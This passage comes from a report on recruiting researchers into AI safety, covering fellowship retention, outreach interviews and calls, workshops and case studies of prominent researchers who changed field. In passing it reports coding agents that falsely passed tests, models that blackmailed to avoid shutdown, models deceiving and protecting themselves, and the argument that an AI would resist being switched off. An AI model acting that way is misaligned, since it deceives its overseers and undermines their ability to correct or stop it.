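Selecting for motivation makes this worse. More committed applicants are more likely to stay in AI safety, but they were also more likely to enter it anyway. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* points out that a fellowship which admits less committed people may lose more of them afterwards, but has a greater chance of changing what they do. A programme that retains 50% of its participants could therefore add more researchers than one that retains 80%.

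MATS could get a much better estimate by comparing its fellows with applicants it nearly accepted. In 2026 it made 120 offers and put about 63 people on its waiting list. The two groups should be fairly similar, because MATS found that application data explained only 8% to 34% of the variation in mentors' ratings of the people it admitted, depending on the cohort. If 80% of fellows and 60% of comparable people on the waiting list were working on safety three years later, MATS could reasonably claim about 20 extra researchers for every 100 fellows. Some people on a waiting list get in later or go to a similar programme, so MATS would need to track what they did next.

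### Two thousand fellows a year

*Talent Constraints in AI Safety* projects that 2,000 to 2,500 people will complete a fellowship in 2026, about twice the field's full-time workforce in the 2025 count. MATS now runs three programmes a year, and its *Cross-cohort validation & discovery* reports that its applicant pool grew from 878 to 2,210 over four cohorts.

If 80% of all these fellows stayed, AI safety would gain 1,600 to 2,000 people in one year, which is hard to believe. Some fellows probably complete more than one programme and are counted more than once. The review also gives reasons to expect lower retention outside MATS, especially after short or remote programmes. MATS is prestigious and may be better at placing people than most other programmes.

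AI safety fellowships are very hard to get into. Many accept fewer than 3% of applicants, which makes them more selective than Ivy League universities, and MATS accepted about 5% in summer 2026. These rates exaggerate how many people the field turns away, because the same person can apply to several programmes. Many fellowships also take fewer people than they have room for, so the number of places isn't the only limit on admissions.

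High selectivity would be less of a worry if programmes could reliably pick the best people. MATS found that scores on a programming test predicted who got in, but not how mentors later rated them. Mentors' average ratings also hardly changed between the sixth and ninth cohorts, despite changes to the selection process. Some applicants MATS rejected would probably have done as well as those it accepted. Passing the names of strong rejected applicants to other programmes, as the review suggests, would cost far less than finding new ones.

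Another entry-level fellowship is therefore likely to add less than the first few did, particularly as there are too few senior researchers to mentor existing fellows. New training programmes are still valuable, according to the review, if they recruit more senior people or prepare participants for jobs that organisations struggle to fill. Such programmes would try to recruit many of the same people as programmes for redirecting established researchers.

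## How established researchers respond when approached

Much of the evidence on how established researchers respond to recruiters comes from Vael Gates, who interviewed 97 machine learning researchers in 2022. Gates then founded Arkose, a nonprofit whose staff held shorter calls with another 311 people before it closed in 2025. Hundreds more have attended workshops run by FAR.AI, a safety research nonprofit that Gates later joined.

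### Ninety-seven interviews

Gates spent 40 to 60 minutes with each of 97 people in February and March 2022. She found 92 of them through papers submitted to NeurIPS or ICML in 2021, and the other five through recommendations. Forty-five were students, and the median age was about 30. Only 18 were professors or senior research scientists, though a few others with less common job titles may also count as established.

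Gates asked when AI might become general enough to do every current human job, then put two arguments to each person. The first was that highly intelligent systems will fail to do exactly what their designers intended, and that this is dangerous. Gates gave the example of an AI chief executive told to maximise profit without exploiting people, an instruction nobody knows how to turn into precise mathematics. The second was that such a system would have a reason to stop people switching it off, because it couldn't achieve its goals once it was off.

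Of the 95 people who responded to the first argument, 55 accepted it at some point in the conversation and 58 rejected it at some point, so at least 18 did both. The second argument was also accepted by 55 people at some point. The sceptics often thought that developers would solve the problem in the normal course of their work, would catch failures in testing, or wouldn't give a system goals that led to trouble. Others said that people have conflicting goals too, or that alignment doesn't need to be perfect. Seventeen were more worried about people misusing AI.

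Gates also asked some of them whether they would work on alignment. Of the 55 who answered, three already did and 13 were potentially interested. Those 13 were 24% of the people who answered, but Gates tended not to ask people who had rejected the arguments or thought advanced AI would never arrive. They were 13% of all 97. Almost all of the 13 said they would first need to learn more, or need a more specific research question or some incentive.

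Most of the researchers who declined felt the problem wasn't theirs to solve, since they had other priorities, interests and skills. Some thought they were too far from the forefront of AI research to be useful. Others wanted to see examples of the risks in existing systems.

Examples are much easier to find now than in 2022, when a recruiter had few to show. *AI in 2025* (Gleave, 2025) describes coding agents that altered code to falsely pass tests, and models that resorted to blackmail in simulations when they faced a shutdown. Better examples don't help with the other objections, though. A computer vision specialist can find the blackmail results alarming and still think someone else should deal with them.

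### What predicted interest

People who expected advanced AI sooner were more interested in working on alignment. Those who thought it was more than 200 years away showed about as little interest as those who thought it would never come, although Gates rarely asked that last group.

Accepting the first argument made almost no difference to people's interest in working on alignment. Among the 50 people who gave an opinion on both, 32% of those who accepted the argument were interested or already doing the work, compared with 31% of those who rejected it.

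Gates suspects that people understood the question more practically, as being about whether they were free to take on an alignment-related project close to their existing research. If so, a researcher who is convinced of the risk still needs a problem that suits their skills. A list of such problems may help recruiters more than a better argument for worrying, at least with people who already think advanced AI is coming.

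Prior knowledge mattered more. Of those who had heard of AI safety and answered the question about working on alignment, 37% were interested or already involved, compared with 10% of those who hadn't heard of it. Familiarity may create interest, or interested people may have already gone looking for information.

Researchers at higher-ranked universities were also more likely to accept both arguments (a correlation of 0.37 among 67 people). So were researchers with a higher h-index, which measures both how much someone has published and how often that work is cited. This is encouraging for recruiting the best people. However, the analysis tested a very large number of correlations without correcting for how many it tested, so some will have looked strong by luck. Differences between research fields were even less reliable, but people working on statistical inference or reinforcement learning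 (training by trial and error) seemed more receptive than those in computer vision.

### Five months later

In July 2022, Gates emailed 86 of the 97 interviewees with follow-up questions, and 82 replied. Forty-two (51%) said the interview had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 12 (15%) said it had led them to do something new at work.

The programme got replies from 95% of the people it contacted, which is rare in this area, so non-response hardly affects these percentages. The answers themselves are harder to interpret, because a new action at work could be a research project or a conversation with a colleague, and nobody checked which.

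The 12 people who did something new had all either said no or not answered when asked in the interview if they were interested in alignment research. Of the 13 who had expressed interest, 11 answered the follow-up, and none of those 11 had done anything new. If they had acted as often as the people who said no (7 of 28), about three would have. With so few people this could be chance, but it is a good reason not to count a professor as a recruit just because they express interest.

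A better sign was whether people said during the interview that they had changed their mind about something. Of the 58 who answered, 24 said they had, and these 24 were considerably more likely to report a lasting effect months later. Nobody who said they hadn't changed their mind later did anything new at work. Age, seniority and views on the arguments were weak predictors of who would be affected.

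Gates held these conversations before the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, using GPT-3 as an example of recent progress. Three-quarters of the interviewees thought advanced AI would arrive eventually, but only about a third of those expected it within 50 years. People who expected it sooner were more interested, so repeating the interviews now would probably identify more potential recruits.

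### What researchers think about safety

More recent survey results differ on how worried researchers are, largely because the survey questions differ. For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) used 42 of Gates's transcripts to write statements about AI risk and asked 111 people, most of them academics, how much they agreed. About 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and only 17% thought that safety work often slows important progress and wastes time.

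But 43% thought that people generally overstate the catastrophic risks, and 42% agreed that AGI was too far away to worry about. Field defined AGI (artificial general intelligence) as AI that does scientific and technical research better than the best human scientists. At least 19% must have agreed both that researchers should be concerned and that AGI was too far away to worry about. Some may have had nearer catastrophes in mind, such as terrorists using AI to make a weapon. Others probably agreed with the first statement because it is easy to agree with.

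Field emailed 1,090 people, and only about 10% responded. People who care about AI risk were probably more willing to fill in the survey, so 77% is likely too high for the profession as a whole.

Field also found that the least concerned people knew least about safety research. According to Field's summary, only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to share some intermediate aims, such as self-preservation. The detailed results contradict this figure, implying that about 37% knew at least a little about the idea. Both figures mean that most respondents didn't know a basic term in the field. Field concludes that safety advocates should begin by explaining the concepts. That may help, but worried people also have more reason to learn the vocabulary, so teaching it to others won't necessarily make them worried.

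Researchers sound much less concerned about existential risk when they have to raise the subject themselves. A team at University College London asked more than 4,000 AI researchers in over 90 countries what worried them most about AI. *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* (Karanam, autumn 2025) reports the results. Only 3.4% of the 3,718 answers analysed mentioned existential risk, and 4.0% mentioned alignment or control. Malicious use came first at 10.6%, followed by misuse, misinformation and the effect on jobs.

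A researcher who names misinformation as their greatest worry may still be willing to study how to control AI systems, so the 3.4% is a poor guide to how many people a funder could recruit. Even so, the two categories closest to safety in the narrow sense contain up to 275 people, which is a lot compared with the roughly 600 full-time technical safety researchers in the 2025 count. Some of the 275 may already work on safety, but a recruiter who could identify the rest would have a much better list than one drawn at random from conference authors.

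### Arkose's calls

Arkose tried to reach researchers on a larger scale by inviting 200 to 500 machine learning professionals to a call each week, and 2.3% responded. Between December 2023 and June 2025, its staff spoke to 311 people. The staff introduced catastrophic risks from AI, discussed safety research related to the person's own work and suggested jobs, grants and courses. Calls lasted 37 minutes on average, and 96% of people had only one. Arkose could then introduce people to one of 41 expert advisers, and 114 people set goals for the staff to check on later.

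Of Arkose's 311 calls, 179 came from emails to researchers with papers at NeurIPS, ICML or ICLR. If everyone who responded had booked a call, those 179 calls would have taken about 7,800 invitations. But sending 200 to 500 a week for the whole 18 months would make about 15,600 to 39,000. Either Arkose didn't send invitations every week or many people who responded never had a call. Depending on the explanation, Arkose needed between 44 and 218 emails for each call.

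After the call, 52% of participants filled in a feedback form, and 78% of those, about 126 people, said the call had accelerated their involvement in AI safety. If it did nothing for those who didn't fill in the form, it accelerated the involvement of 41% of participants (0.52 × 0.78). In the best case, 1,000 invitations led to 23 calls, 12 feedback forms and nine people who said the call had accelerated their involvement.

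The 78% is a self-reported prediction, which people made immediately after a friendly call with the organisation asking for it. According to Arkose's *Organizational Updates & Ways to Get Involved*, the form asked how much they thought the call would change their involvement. Someone who planned to read a few safety papers in March and now intends to read them in January could truthfully say that the call had accelerated their involvement. The figure doesn't show how many people changed career, or even started a safety project.

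Arkose also sent a form six months after each call. In a funding proposal written after 223 calls, it reported 12 responses. Five people had applied for new jobs because of the call, and three had done research they wouldn't otherwise have done. These are much better measures than acceleration, but it is hard to generalize from 12 people. The share who did new research would be a quarter if those 12 were typical, but just over 1% if nobody else did any. Some of the 223 also hadn't yet had six months to act.

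At a 2.3% response rate, this implies that between 3 and 58 of every 10,000 people invited would do new safety research. Even the lower figure might be acceptable because emails cost almost nothing, but the number of suitable people is limited, and Arkose already had trouble finding them. Its response rate fell from 2.9% to 1.7% after Victoria Brook replaced Gates as director. Arkose thought it had already contacted the most promising people. Brook also worked from Britain, which left fewer convenient times for researchers in the United States.

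### What a month of acceleration costs

Arkose estimated that a year of work at its existing size would cost $300,000, or about $1,000 a call. If s is the share of callers whose involvement it accelerated and g is the average gain in months, the cost of each month gained is

$1,000 ÷ (s × g)

On the feedback form, 42 of the first 115 respondents chose one to three months, the most common answer. The table treats everyone who reported an acceleration as having gained either one month or three.

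| Share of callers accelerated | Cost per month if each gains one month | Cost per month if each gains three months |
|---|---|---|
| 78% (people who gave no feedback gained as often as the rest) | $1,280 | $430 |
| 41% (people who gave no feedback gained nothing) | $2,470 | $820 |

So a month costs roughly $430 to $2,500. Earlier feedback from 86 people gives a slightly better idea of the average gain. 61.6% expected to get involved up to three months sooner, 13.9% expected to gain three to twelve months, and 3.5% reported a significant change of trajectory. Using the midpoint of each range and leaving out the last group gives an average gain of about two months per respondent. More than half of that comes from the 12 people who expected to gain over three months, so the estimate depends heavily on whether they were right.

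Each call may also have cost more in practice. By the time of the proposal, Arkose had received $693,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, a philanthropic funder. If it had spent all of that by the time it had held 311 calls, each call cost about $2,200 and each month gained cost $950 to $5,500. The money also paid for setting up the organisation and for a website with reading lists and job openings that people could use without a call.

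Even $5,500 is well below the maximum of $13,000 a month that a MATS fellowship offers in stipend and computing in autumn 2026. But MATS pays for a month of research, while Arkose paid for the caller to start a month sooner on whatever they were going to do. If only one in ten of the people who reported an acceleration goes on to do safety research, the cost rises from between $430 and $2,500 to between $4,300 and $25,000 for each month of acceleration that leads to safety research. These figures exclude the researcher's salary, which someone else must pay.

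The calculation could also be too pessimistic, because it leaves out people who would never have worked on safety without the call. A professor who then works on safety full time for five years adds 60 months. Between two and six such people would add as much as all the acceleration that Arkose's 126 satisfied callers reported. Three of the first 86 callers to give feedback reported a significant change of trajectory, and the total was still three when 115 had responded. Arkose hasn't published what those three did next, which matters more than whether the typical caller gained one month or three.

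### Why Arkose closed

Arkose closed in June 2025 because it ran out of money. Shortly before, it had appealed for $200,000, which together with its remaining funds would have paid for another year and 300 to 800 more calls. It argued that getting a professor involved one to three months sooner was a great outcome. Several funders had told Arkose that it fell just short of their standard.

By then, Arkose had applied to every major funder of efforts to grow the AI safety field and had received little or no explanation for the rejections. When a reader asked why funders had turned it down despite the good feedback, a staff member suggested that funders might worry that poor outreach would put senior researchers off, but added that this was "just a guess".

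Funders may have had other reasons. Arkose's earlier proposal listed three ways it might fail: there might be too few people to contact, one call might be too little to change someone's research in mid-career, or the field might not be short of researchers. Funders could have believed any of these. They could also have wanted evidence of what people did after their calls, which Arkose was reluctant to publish for privacy reasons. Arkose offered to share more of its results privately, so funders may have seen better or worse evidence than the public did.

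Arkose's closure is therefore weak evidence against redirection. It shows that funders preferred to spend their money elsewhere in 2025, when they could support fellowships with long lists of successful alumni. Arkose's results were harder to demonstrate than a fellowship's, because someone who starts a safety project after a 37-minute call usually stays in the same job, while a fellowship can show where its alumni work.

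Arkose could have run a better test at little cost. It could have chosen at random which of the people who accepted its invitation got a call straight away and which waited six months, then compared what the two groups did during those six months. Randomising the invitations would have worked less well, because so few people accepted that any effect of the calls would have been undetectable among the thousands who ignored the email.

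### Alignment Workshops

FAR.AI approaches researchers in groups. Its Alignment Workshops last a day or two, often just before a major machine learning conference that many guests also attend. According to *San Francisco Alignment Workshop*, people from AI companies and universities organised the first one in February 2023, and 80 leading machine learning researchers attended. In *NOLA Alignment Workshop 2023*, Tan (2024) counted 149 participants in New Orleans that December and more than 500 guests at an evening social. The San Diego workshop in December 2025 had over 300 participants, and Gleave, who leads FAR.AI, called it the largest yet.

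FAR.AI held two more alignment workshops in 2026. More than 200 people attended the one in London in March, according to *London Alignment Workshop 2026* (2026), and nearly 200 attended the one in Seoul in July, according to *Seoul Alignment Workshop 2026: What We Learned* (2026). The talks covered the inner workings of models, tests for deception, and regulation.

The workshops offer some of what Gates's interviewees asked for, because speakers describe specific problems that visitors could work on. In London, Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind told theorists that their ideas would be more useful to experimental researchers if they produced testable predictions and accounted for computing costs. In Seoul, Alan Chan of the research organisation GovAI asked the audience to develop ways to measure whether safety research is keeping up with AI's growing abilities. A professor could give either suggestion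 to a doctoral student.

Many attendees don't need redirecting, however. Speakers have included the leaders of safety teams at the main AI companies and of several safety nonprofits, and some of the other attendees are newcomers. *My First AI Safety Workshop*, a career changer's account of the London event, describes the talks as a quick survey of the field and the conversations with experienced researchers as the most valuable part. Rising attendance could therefore mean that more established researchers are interested, or simply that the safety field has grown.

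FAR.AI has published attendance figures, summaries and recordings, but no measure of how the workshops affected participants. Tan mentions positive feedback without giving numbers. According to FAR.AI's *Seoul Alignment Workshop 2026*, the series aims to help participants understand the risks and find promising research directions, so it would be unfair to judge the workshops only by how many people changed research topic.

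It would still be worth finding out whether the first workshop led its 80 guests to work on safety. Nearly four years have passed, and their publications are public. FAR.AI could count how many guests had written a safety paper before February 2023 and how many have done so since, then make the same comparison for people who were invited but couldn't attend. Interest in AI safety also grew quickly among researchers who attended no workshop, so counting only the guests would attribute to the event much of the change that was due to ChatGPT.

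## Established researchers who moved into safety

Gates and Arkose seldom knew whether the people they spoke to ever changed research topic. A few prominent researchers have done so publicly, and their own web pages, posts and interviews show roughly how it happened.

The best-known established researcher to move into safety is Yoshua Bengio, a Université de Montréal professor who won the Turing Award, computing's most prestigious prize, for his work on deep learning. In June 2025 he launched LawZero, a nonprofit that tries to design AI systems to be safe from the start. It had roughly $30 million in funding, according to Axios' *AI pioneer Bengio launches $30M nonprofit to rethink safety* (2025). LawZero (2025) said it was founded in response to evidence that leading models were learning to deceive people, protect themselves and pursue the wrong goals. Bengio told Axios that it was "crazy"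 to keep using humans as the template for intelligent machines.

Yoshua Bengio planned to step down as scientific director of Mila, Quebec's AI institute, to concentrate on his new organisation, LawZero, according to The Decoder's *Yoshua Bengio launches LawZero to develop safe AI systems*. LawZero started with more than 15 researchers, and its first project was Scientist AI, a system meant to act as a guardrail for AI agents, according to Bloomberg's *AI Pioneer Launches Research Group to Help Build Safer Agents* (2025). In January he told Fortune (2026) that his optimism had risen "by a big margin" in a year because his latest research pointed to a technical solution to the biggest risks. His optimism about his own project is weak evidence that it will work, but he has stayed with it. Few other professors could raise that much money or hire that many people at once, so his career is a poor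 guide to what a typical professor would do.

### Four other moves

David Duvenaud's move was temporary. He is an associate professor at the University of Toronto who helped shape probabilistic deep learning, which builds uncertainty into neural networks. According to his CV, he led Anthropic's Alignment Evaluations team from June 2023 to October 2024. He and the team of five built tests that the company had committed to in its safety policy. His advisory roles at the AI company Cohere and at an investment firm ended the month he joined. Funders worried that researchers are relabelling existing work as safety should look for this sort of change.

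The main result was a set of sabotage evaluations, one of which tests whether a model can secretly mislead a person while helping them with a task. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Safeguarding the future* credits Duvenaud and his Toronto colleague Roger Grosse with pivotal roles in this work. Duvenaud then returned to Toronto and, according to MATS's *David Duvenaud*, now works mainly on what it would take to keep states and institutions aligned with human interests once AGI exists. He stayed in AI safety, but a funder who had backed him to test models would have ended up with a researcher who mainly studies institutions.

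Boaz Barak, a theoretical computer scientist, kept his post as a Harvard professor and, according to his biography, also works on alignment as a member of OpenAI's technical staff. His LessWrong posts show his route into safety. In November 2022 he co-wrote one arguing that AI would change the world but wouldn't take it over by out-planning people. By January 2026 he was co-writing for OpenAI's alignment blog about confessions, a method for getting models to report their own misbehaviour.

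The mathematician Jacob Tsimerman of the University of Toronto won the Fields Medal in July 2026 and announced at the press conference afterwards that he was going to OpenAI to work on safety. *U of T professor Jacob Tsimerman, who won math's highest prize* (Rieger, 2026) reported that he was leaving the university, but *The Math Superstar Who's Terrified of AI* (Cohen, 2026) described a leave of absence.

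Less than seven weeks later, Tsimerman announced that he had also co-founded the Mathematical AI Safety Institute (MAISI) and would be its scientific director. MAISI will bring up to 30 mathematics professors to the San Francisco Bay Area for a semester, with an initial $10 million from Coefficient Giving, according to *Fields-winning Canadian math researcher launches AI safety institute* (Hemmadi, 2026). It isn't clear how he will divide his time between the institute and OpenAI.

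The table adds Scott Aaronson, a quantum computing theorist at the University of Texas at Austin.

| Researcher and earlier subject | What prompted the move | Date and kind of move | First safety work | Main output so far | Still in safety? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yoshua Bengio, deep learning | Signs of deception and self-preservation in leading models | June 2025, founded LawZero | Before the move | Scientist AI, a proposed guardrail for agents | Yes |
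| Scott Aaronson, quantum computing theory | GPT-3 and DALL-E 2, then a message from OpenAI | June 2022, one-year leave at OpenAI that became two | Within six months | A method for watermarking AI text | Partly, alongside quantum computing |
| David Duvenaud, probabilistic deep learning | Not given in his CV | June 2023, extended sabbatical at Anthropic | Within 16 months | Sabotage evaluations | Yes, on a different safety problem |
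| Boaz Barak, theoretical computer science | Not given in his biography | Date unclear, OpenAI post held alongside his Harvard chair | Unclear | Work on confessions, a Harvard course | Yes |
| Jacob Tsimerman, number theory | Fear of human extinction, and AI's progress in mathematics | July 2026, leave at OpenAI, then co-founded MAISI | A year before the move | A 2025 paper on ways AI could kill most people | Too early to tell |

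### Aaronson's leave from quantum computing

Of the five, Aaronson has written most openly about his move, and he comes closest to having tried safety and gone back. In June 2022 he announced in *OpenAI!* that he would spend a year at OpenAI while keeping 30% of his time for his quantum computing centre, students and postdocs. He planned to return to quantum computing full time afterwards.

It had started when readers of his blog asked what it would take to get him to work on alignment. He answered that money wasn't the main thing. He would need a technical question, even a small one, that he had an unusual angle on and might be able to answer. He said he had a terrible record of working on subjects merely because he felt he should. Jan Leike, an alignment researcher at OpenAI, saw the exchange and wrote to ask whether he was serious.

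Recruitment rarely takes less effort than that, but Aaronson was nearly ready when Leike's message reached him. Since about 2005 he had known of people who worried about AI risk, but he had kept his distance because he couldn't see what anyone could usefully do about it. GPT-3 and the image generator DALL-E 2 changed his mind by giving researchers real systems on which to test their ideas. So did the theoretical work of Paul Christiano, a former undergraduate student of his who had left quantum computing for safety years earlier.

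Aaronson arrived at OpenAI without a project. He considered studying how a system can learn when one wrong move could be fatal, what counts as an explanation of a neural network's output, and how a weak agent could check the work of a stronger one. OpenAI's team was most interested in the last of these. Computer scientists have proved that a weak verifier can learn the truth by questioning a powerful but untrustworthy prover. In his October 2025 talk *Theory and AI Alignment*, Aaronson explains that those theorems apply only to claims stated in mathematical form, and nobody knows how to state "this AI will do what I want" that way. After three years, he still hoped to do something exciting with the idea.

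Aaronson's best-known result, a way to detect text written by a language model, wasn't among the projects he had listed. A language model gives every possible next word a probability and then picks one at random. Aaronson proposed replacing the random picks with the output of a secret formula that looks random and leaves the probabilities unchanged. The writing is as good as before, but anyone with the key can detect a statistical pattern and be more than 99.9% confident that the text came from the model. He worked this out before the release of ChatGPT, which came less than six months after he started.

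OpenAI never used Aaronson's watermark, partly because it feared customers would dislike watermarks and switch to a competitor. Google DeepMind built something extremely similar into Gemini but gives few people access to the detection tool. A student can defeat Aaronson's version by asking for an essay in French and running it through a translation program. Some colleagues in alignment told him they cared about preventing human extinction, not about catching undergraduates who cheat. He replied that watermarking raises the general question of whether people can mark an AI so that they will always recognise its output.

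Aaronson was still on a planned one-year visit to OpenAI when Filan (2023) interviewed him that April. The visit lasted two years. By May 2024, Leike had resigned and OpenAI was splitting up the team Aaronson belonged to. In *Openness on OpenAI*, Aaronson wrote that he hoped to spend his last months there getting watermarking deployed. He then returned to Austin with a three-year grant from Coefficient Giving to build an alignment group, and he now describes himself as "moonlighting" in the subject.

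In the 2025 talk he said that progress in alignment had been almost entirely empirical, and that he still had no systematic answer to what theorists could contribute. He offered "a collection of vignettes", problems on which theory had helped or plausibly could. This is a modest result from someone about as able as any recruiter could hope for, at least if the aim was to reduce catastrophic risk. Other theorists have taken watermarking well beyond his version, so his work wasn't a failure. But his experience suggests that a brilliant record in a neighbouring subject doesn't guarantee one in alignment.

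### What changed their minds

Progress in AI seems to have moved these people more than any recruiter's argument did. Aaronson cites GPT-3, and LawZero cites the behaviour of recent models. Tsimerman had grown more concerned over about a decade of watching neural networks improve. He also expects AI to end mathematics as a profession, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #77*, and before his move he had stopped accepting graduate students who weren't engaging with it.

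This fits Gates's finding that accepting an argument for AI risk made almost no difference to people's interest in working on alignment. Barak, for example, published an essay called *Why I am not a longtermist* and works on alignment anyway. Recruiters who insist on a particular philosophy about the far future would not have recruited him.

If surprise matters this much, the best time to approach researchers is probably soon after AI has done something remarkable in their subject, and for mathematicians that time is now. The Sydney Mathematical Research Institute's *Focus Period, ‘Mathematical Science of AI Safety’* ran for six weeks in late 2025 on the premise that many mathematicians want to contribute but don't have a clear way to start. MAISI will offer them a semester, starting in January 2027.

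Wanting to help may not be enough. A commenter on the LessWrong post *mathematicians are feeling the doom*, who admits to being unsure, writes that pointing people at the alignment problem doesn't seem to work. The commenter suggests several possible reasons, including overconfidence and years spent on whatever is easiest to see. Aaronson's experience gives this some support, although his difficulty was different: he couldn't find enough problems suited to his methods, and he knew it.

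### Old methods and new problems

Most of the five brought methods from their earlier fields. When a reader asked Aaronson whether he was too old, at 41, to contribute to AI, he answered that he would be doing the same kind of theory as before in a new area, not writing machine learning code. Tsimerman made the largest change of field, from number theory, but he too wants to use the formal language and verification methods of mathematics. Luca Ambrogioni, a machine learning professor, compared Tsimerman's appointment to hiring the footballer Lionel Messi as a project manager.

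In Be Giant's *Canada’s star mathematician races to help establish safe superintelligence*, Tsimerman argues that nobody yet has the right ideas for making superintelligence safe, and that mathematicians are used to working on problems whose answers they don't know. This is a fair defence of hiring mathematicians in general, but it would be more convincing with an example of a safety problem that a mathematician solved and machine learning researchers couldn't.

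Researchers who keep their methods can start quickly, but they may choose problems to suit those methods. The Institute for Responsible Superintelligence (RESI), founded by researchers from cryptography and other fields, seeks precise definitions of safety and mechanisms with guarantees that people can analyse before they deploy a system. Cryptographers are very good at this, but whether AI safety needs it depends on whether anyone can define safe behaviour precisely enough, which is the difficulty Aaronson ran into. The argument for trying is that methods that have only been tested in experiments may fail on a system much more capable than the ones in those experiments.

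Established researchers who moved into safety often got their research problems from people already in the field. Duvenaud's came from Anthropic's policy commitments. One of Aaronson's came from Christiano, who asked how hard it is to distinguish a random neural network from one that has a particular property for every possible input. Christiano conjectured that there is a short proof when the property holds.

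Aaronson and an undergraduate, John Dunbar, worked out for which random networks Christiano's question makes sense, but they haven't answered it. For networks that are exponentially wider than they are deep, outputs for different inputs are nearly unrelated exactly when the function each artificial neuron applies averages zero over inputs drawn from a bell curve. Aaronson now asks alignment researchers to send his group more problems, and says he would like it to be a sort of consulting service for them.

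A redirected professor therefore still needs some time from people who know the field, though perhaps only a few conversations rather than the weekly meetings a fellow needs. Christiano's role also makes the two routes seem to compete less. He entered safety as a young researcher, and his work later gave his old professor a reason to move into it too.

### Slow decisions and quick results

Redirection is expected to be fast, and in these cases it was, once the researcher had decided to move. Aaronson had a result within six months. Going by the date in *Avoiding A.I. Disasters*, a Meetup notice for one of Duvenaud's later talks, the sabotage evaluations came out 16 months after he joined Anthropic, though he may have finished smaller pieces of work before then. Tsimerman co-wrote his paper on how AI could kill most or all of humanity a year before he announced his move.

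The decision took much longer. Aaronson first got to know the AI risk community seventeen years before he took leave to work at OpenAI. Bengio testified before a US Senate subcommittee in 2023 and founded LawZero two years later. Most professors a funder approaches at random will be near the start of this process, and it may take years for a few of them to reach the end. Looking for people who have already started writing about AI risk shortens the wait, but the funder will more often pay for a move that was going to happen anyway.

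### Whether students followed

The case for redirection depends heavily on professors bringing their laboratories with them, and none of the five clearly did. Aaronson kept part of his week for his quantum students while he was at OpenAI, and later advertised for new doctoral students and postdocs to work on alignment. Taking on new researchers still adds people to the field, but recruiting and training them takes years.

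In two cases, a student moved before the teacher. Christiano moved before Aaronson, and one of Tsimerman's students was already at Anthropic when Tsimerman announced his own move, according to the Chinese news report *新晋菲尔兹奖得主，当天宣布加入OpenAI* (量子位, 2026). That student may not work on safety, though, since he had just used Claude to disprove the Jacobian conjecture, a famous problem in algebra.

Established researchers who move into safety could contribute more through their teaching than through their laboratories. Barak (2026) posts lecture notes written by students in his Harvard course on alignment and safety. One of the students who wrote up the 8 October lecture was a second-year undergraduate already researching how well models resist attempts to bypass their safeguards. She might have found the subject without him, but a Harvard professor can teach far more students in a course like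 this than he could supervise.

### The people nobody hears about

These five successes don't show how often such moves succeed, because the number of attempts is unknown. If these five were the only successes, the rate would be 25% if 20 established researchers had made a serious attempt to move into AI safety, and 1% if 500 had. Failed attempts are hard to count. A professor who spends a sabbatical reading alignment papers and finds nothing to contribute has little reason to announce it, and no safety organisation will publish a profile about it. Even Aaronson, the most disappointed of the five, still works on alignment.

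The 2026 Fields medallists are a very small sample, but they weren't selected for having successfully moved into safety. After the ceremony, someone asked all four what they would do next. According to Cohen, one planned to carry on with differential equations, one wanted to experiment with AI and one had no idea. Only Tsimerman was going into safety, and he got the headlines. One in four would be an extraordinary rate for a whole profession, but four people are too few to establish it. Colbourn's example of four medallists at Huawei who kept to their old topics also counts against it.

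Another problem is that these researchers are among the most celebrated in their subjects, with tenure or enough standing to find another post. They could take a risk that an assistant professor with two years of funding left could not. It would also be wrong to count both Aaronson and Tsimerman as people who stayed, because Aaronson has been involved for over four years and Tsimerman for a few months.

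The cases also provide little evidence that recruitment programmes work, because none of the five researchers credits one with the move. The closest example is Leike's message to Aaronson, in which Leike offered him a job. Four of the five went to OpenAI or Anthropic, which have well-paid posts, the most capable models and colleagues who already know the problems. Tsimerman thinks a company that builds AI is the best place for him to work on safety. Colbourn wanted to offer prize-winners like him $5 million a year, but Tsimerman moved without that offer.

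Philanthropic money later paid for Aaronson's group and for MAISI. That may be a better use for it than trying to get researchers to move into safety in the first place. In 2022 Aaronson planned to return to quantum computing full time. The grant could well be part of why he didn't, although he might have kept up some alignment work without it.

MAISI could soon provide much better evidence than career histories do. Up to 30 mathematics professors will spend a semester on AI safety, and most will presumably then return to their universities. If the institute publishes the names of everyone it invites, including those who decline, anyone can check in 2029 how many are still writing about safety.

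## What it costs scientists to change subject

Medical research offers better evidence than the careers of a few famous researchers, which can't show what it would take to move a hundred ordinary professors who have no particular wish to move. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) sometimes sets money aside for a chosen topic and invites scientists to apply. The applications show how much money it takes to draw people away from their existing work. Other studies follow what happens to scientists' papers after they change subject.

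### How much money it takes

Most scientists who apply to the NIH propose their own projects. For targeted grants, the NIH publishes a request for applications that describes the research it wants and the money available. *The Elasticity of Science* (Myers, 2020) uses these requests to estimate how far scientists will change direction in return for funding. *How Do We Redirect Scientific Investigation?* (Dinerstein, 2019), a summary of an earlier version of the study, reports that the data cover 2002 to 2009 and that a targeted grant typically paid $2 million to $3 million over four years.

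Myers first had to measure how close each request was to each scientist's earlier papers. He used the algorithm that suggests related articles on PubMed, the main database of medical research. It scores the similarity of two documents, a and b, as

Sim(a, b) = Σ w(j, a) × w(j, b)

where the sum runs over every topic j, and w(j, a) is the weight of that topic in document a. A topic gets more weight if the document mentions it often and few other documents mention it at all. Two abstracts that both mention cells score little for it, because so much of biology is about cells, but two abstracts that keep mentioning dengue score a lot.

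Myers analysed 20.2 million pairs of one scientist and one request for applications, covering roughly 140,000 scientists who could have applied. The scientist applied in only about one pair in 1,800. Scientists were far more likely to apply when the request was similar to their earlier work. *Nudging science in new directions* (American Economic Association, 2020) reports that being in the top percentile of similarity had roughly 100 times the effect of being at the 80th percentile. Scientists at the 80th percentile hardly respond, even though their work is closer to the topic than most. Nearly all the applications a targeted grant attracts will therefore come from people whose work was already very close to its topic.

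Money influenced scientists' decisions to apply much less than similarity did. In most of the checks in Myers's online appendix, a one-standard-deviation increase in similarity raised the chance of applying by 0.12 to 0.24 percentage points, which is several times the average chance of 0.055%. The same increase in money raised it by 0.02 to 0.05 points.

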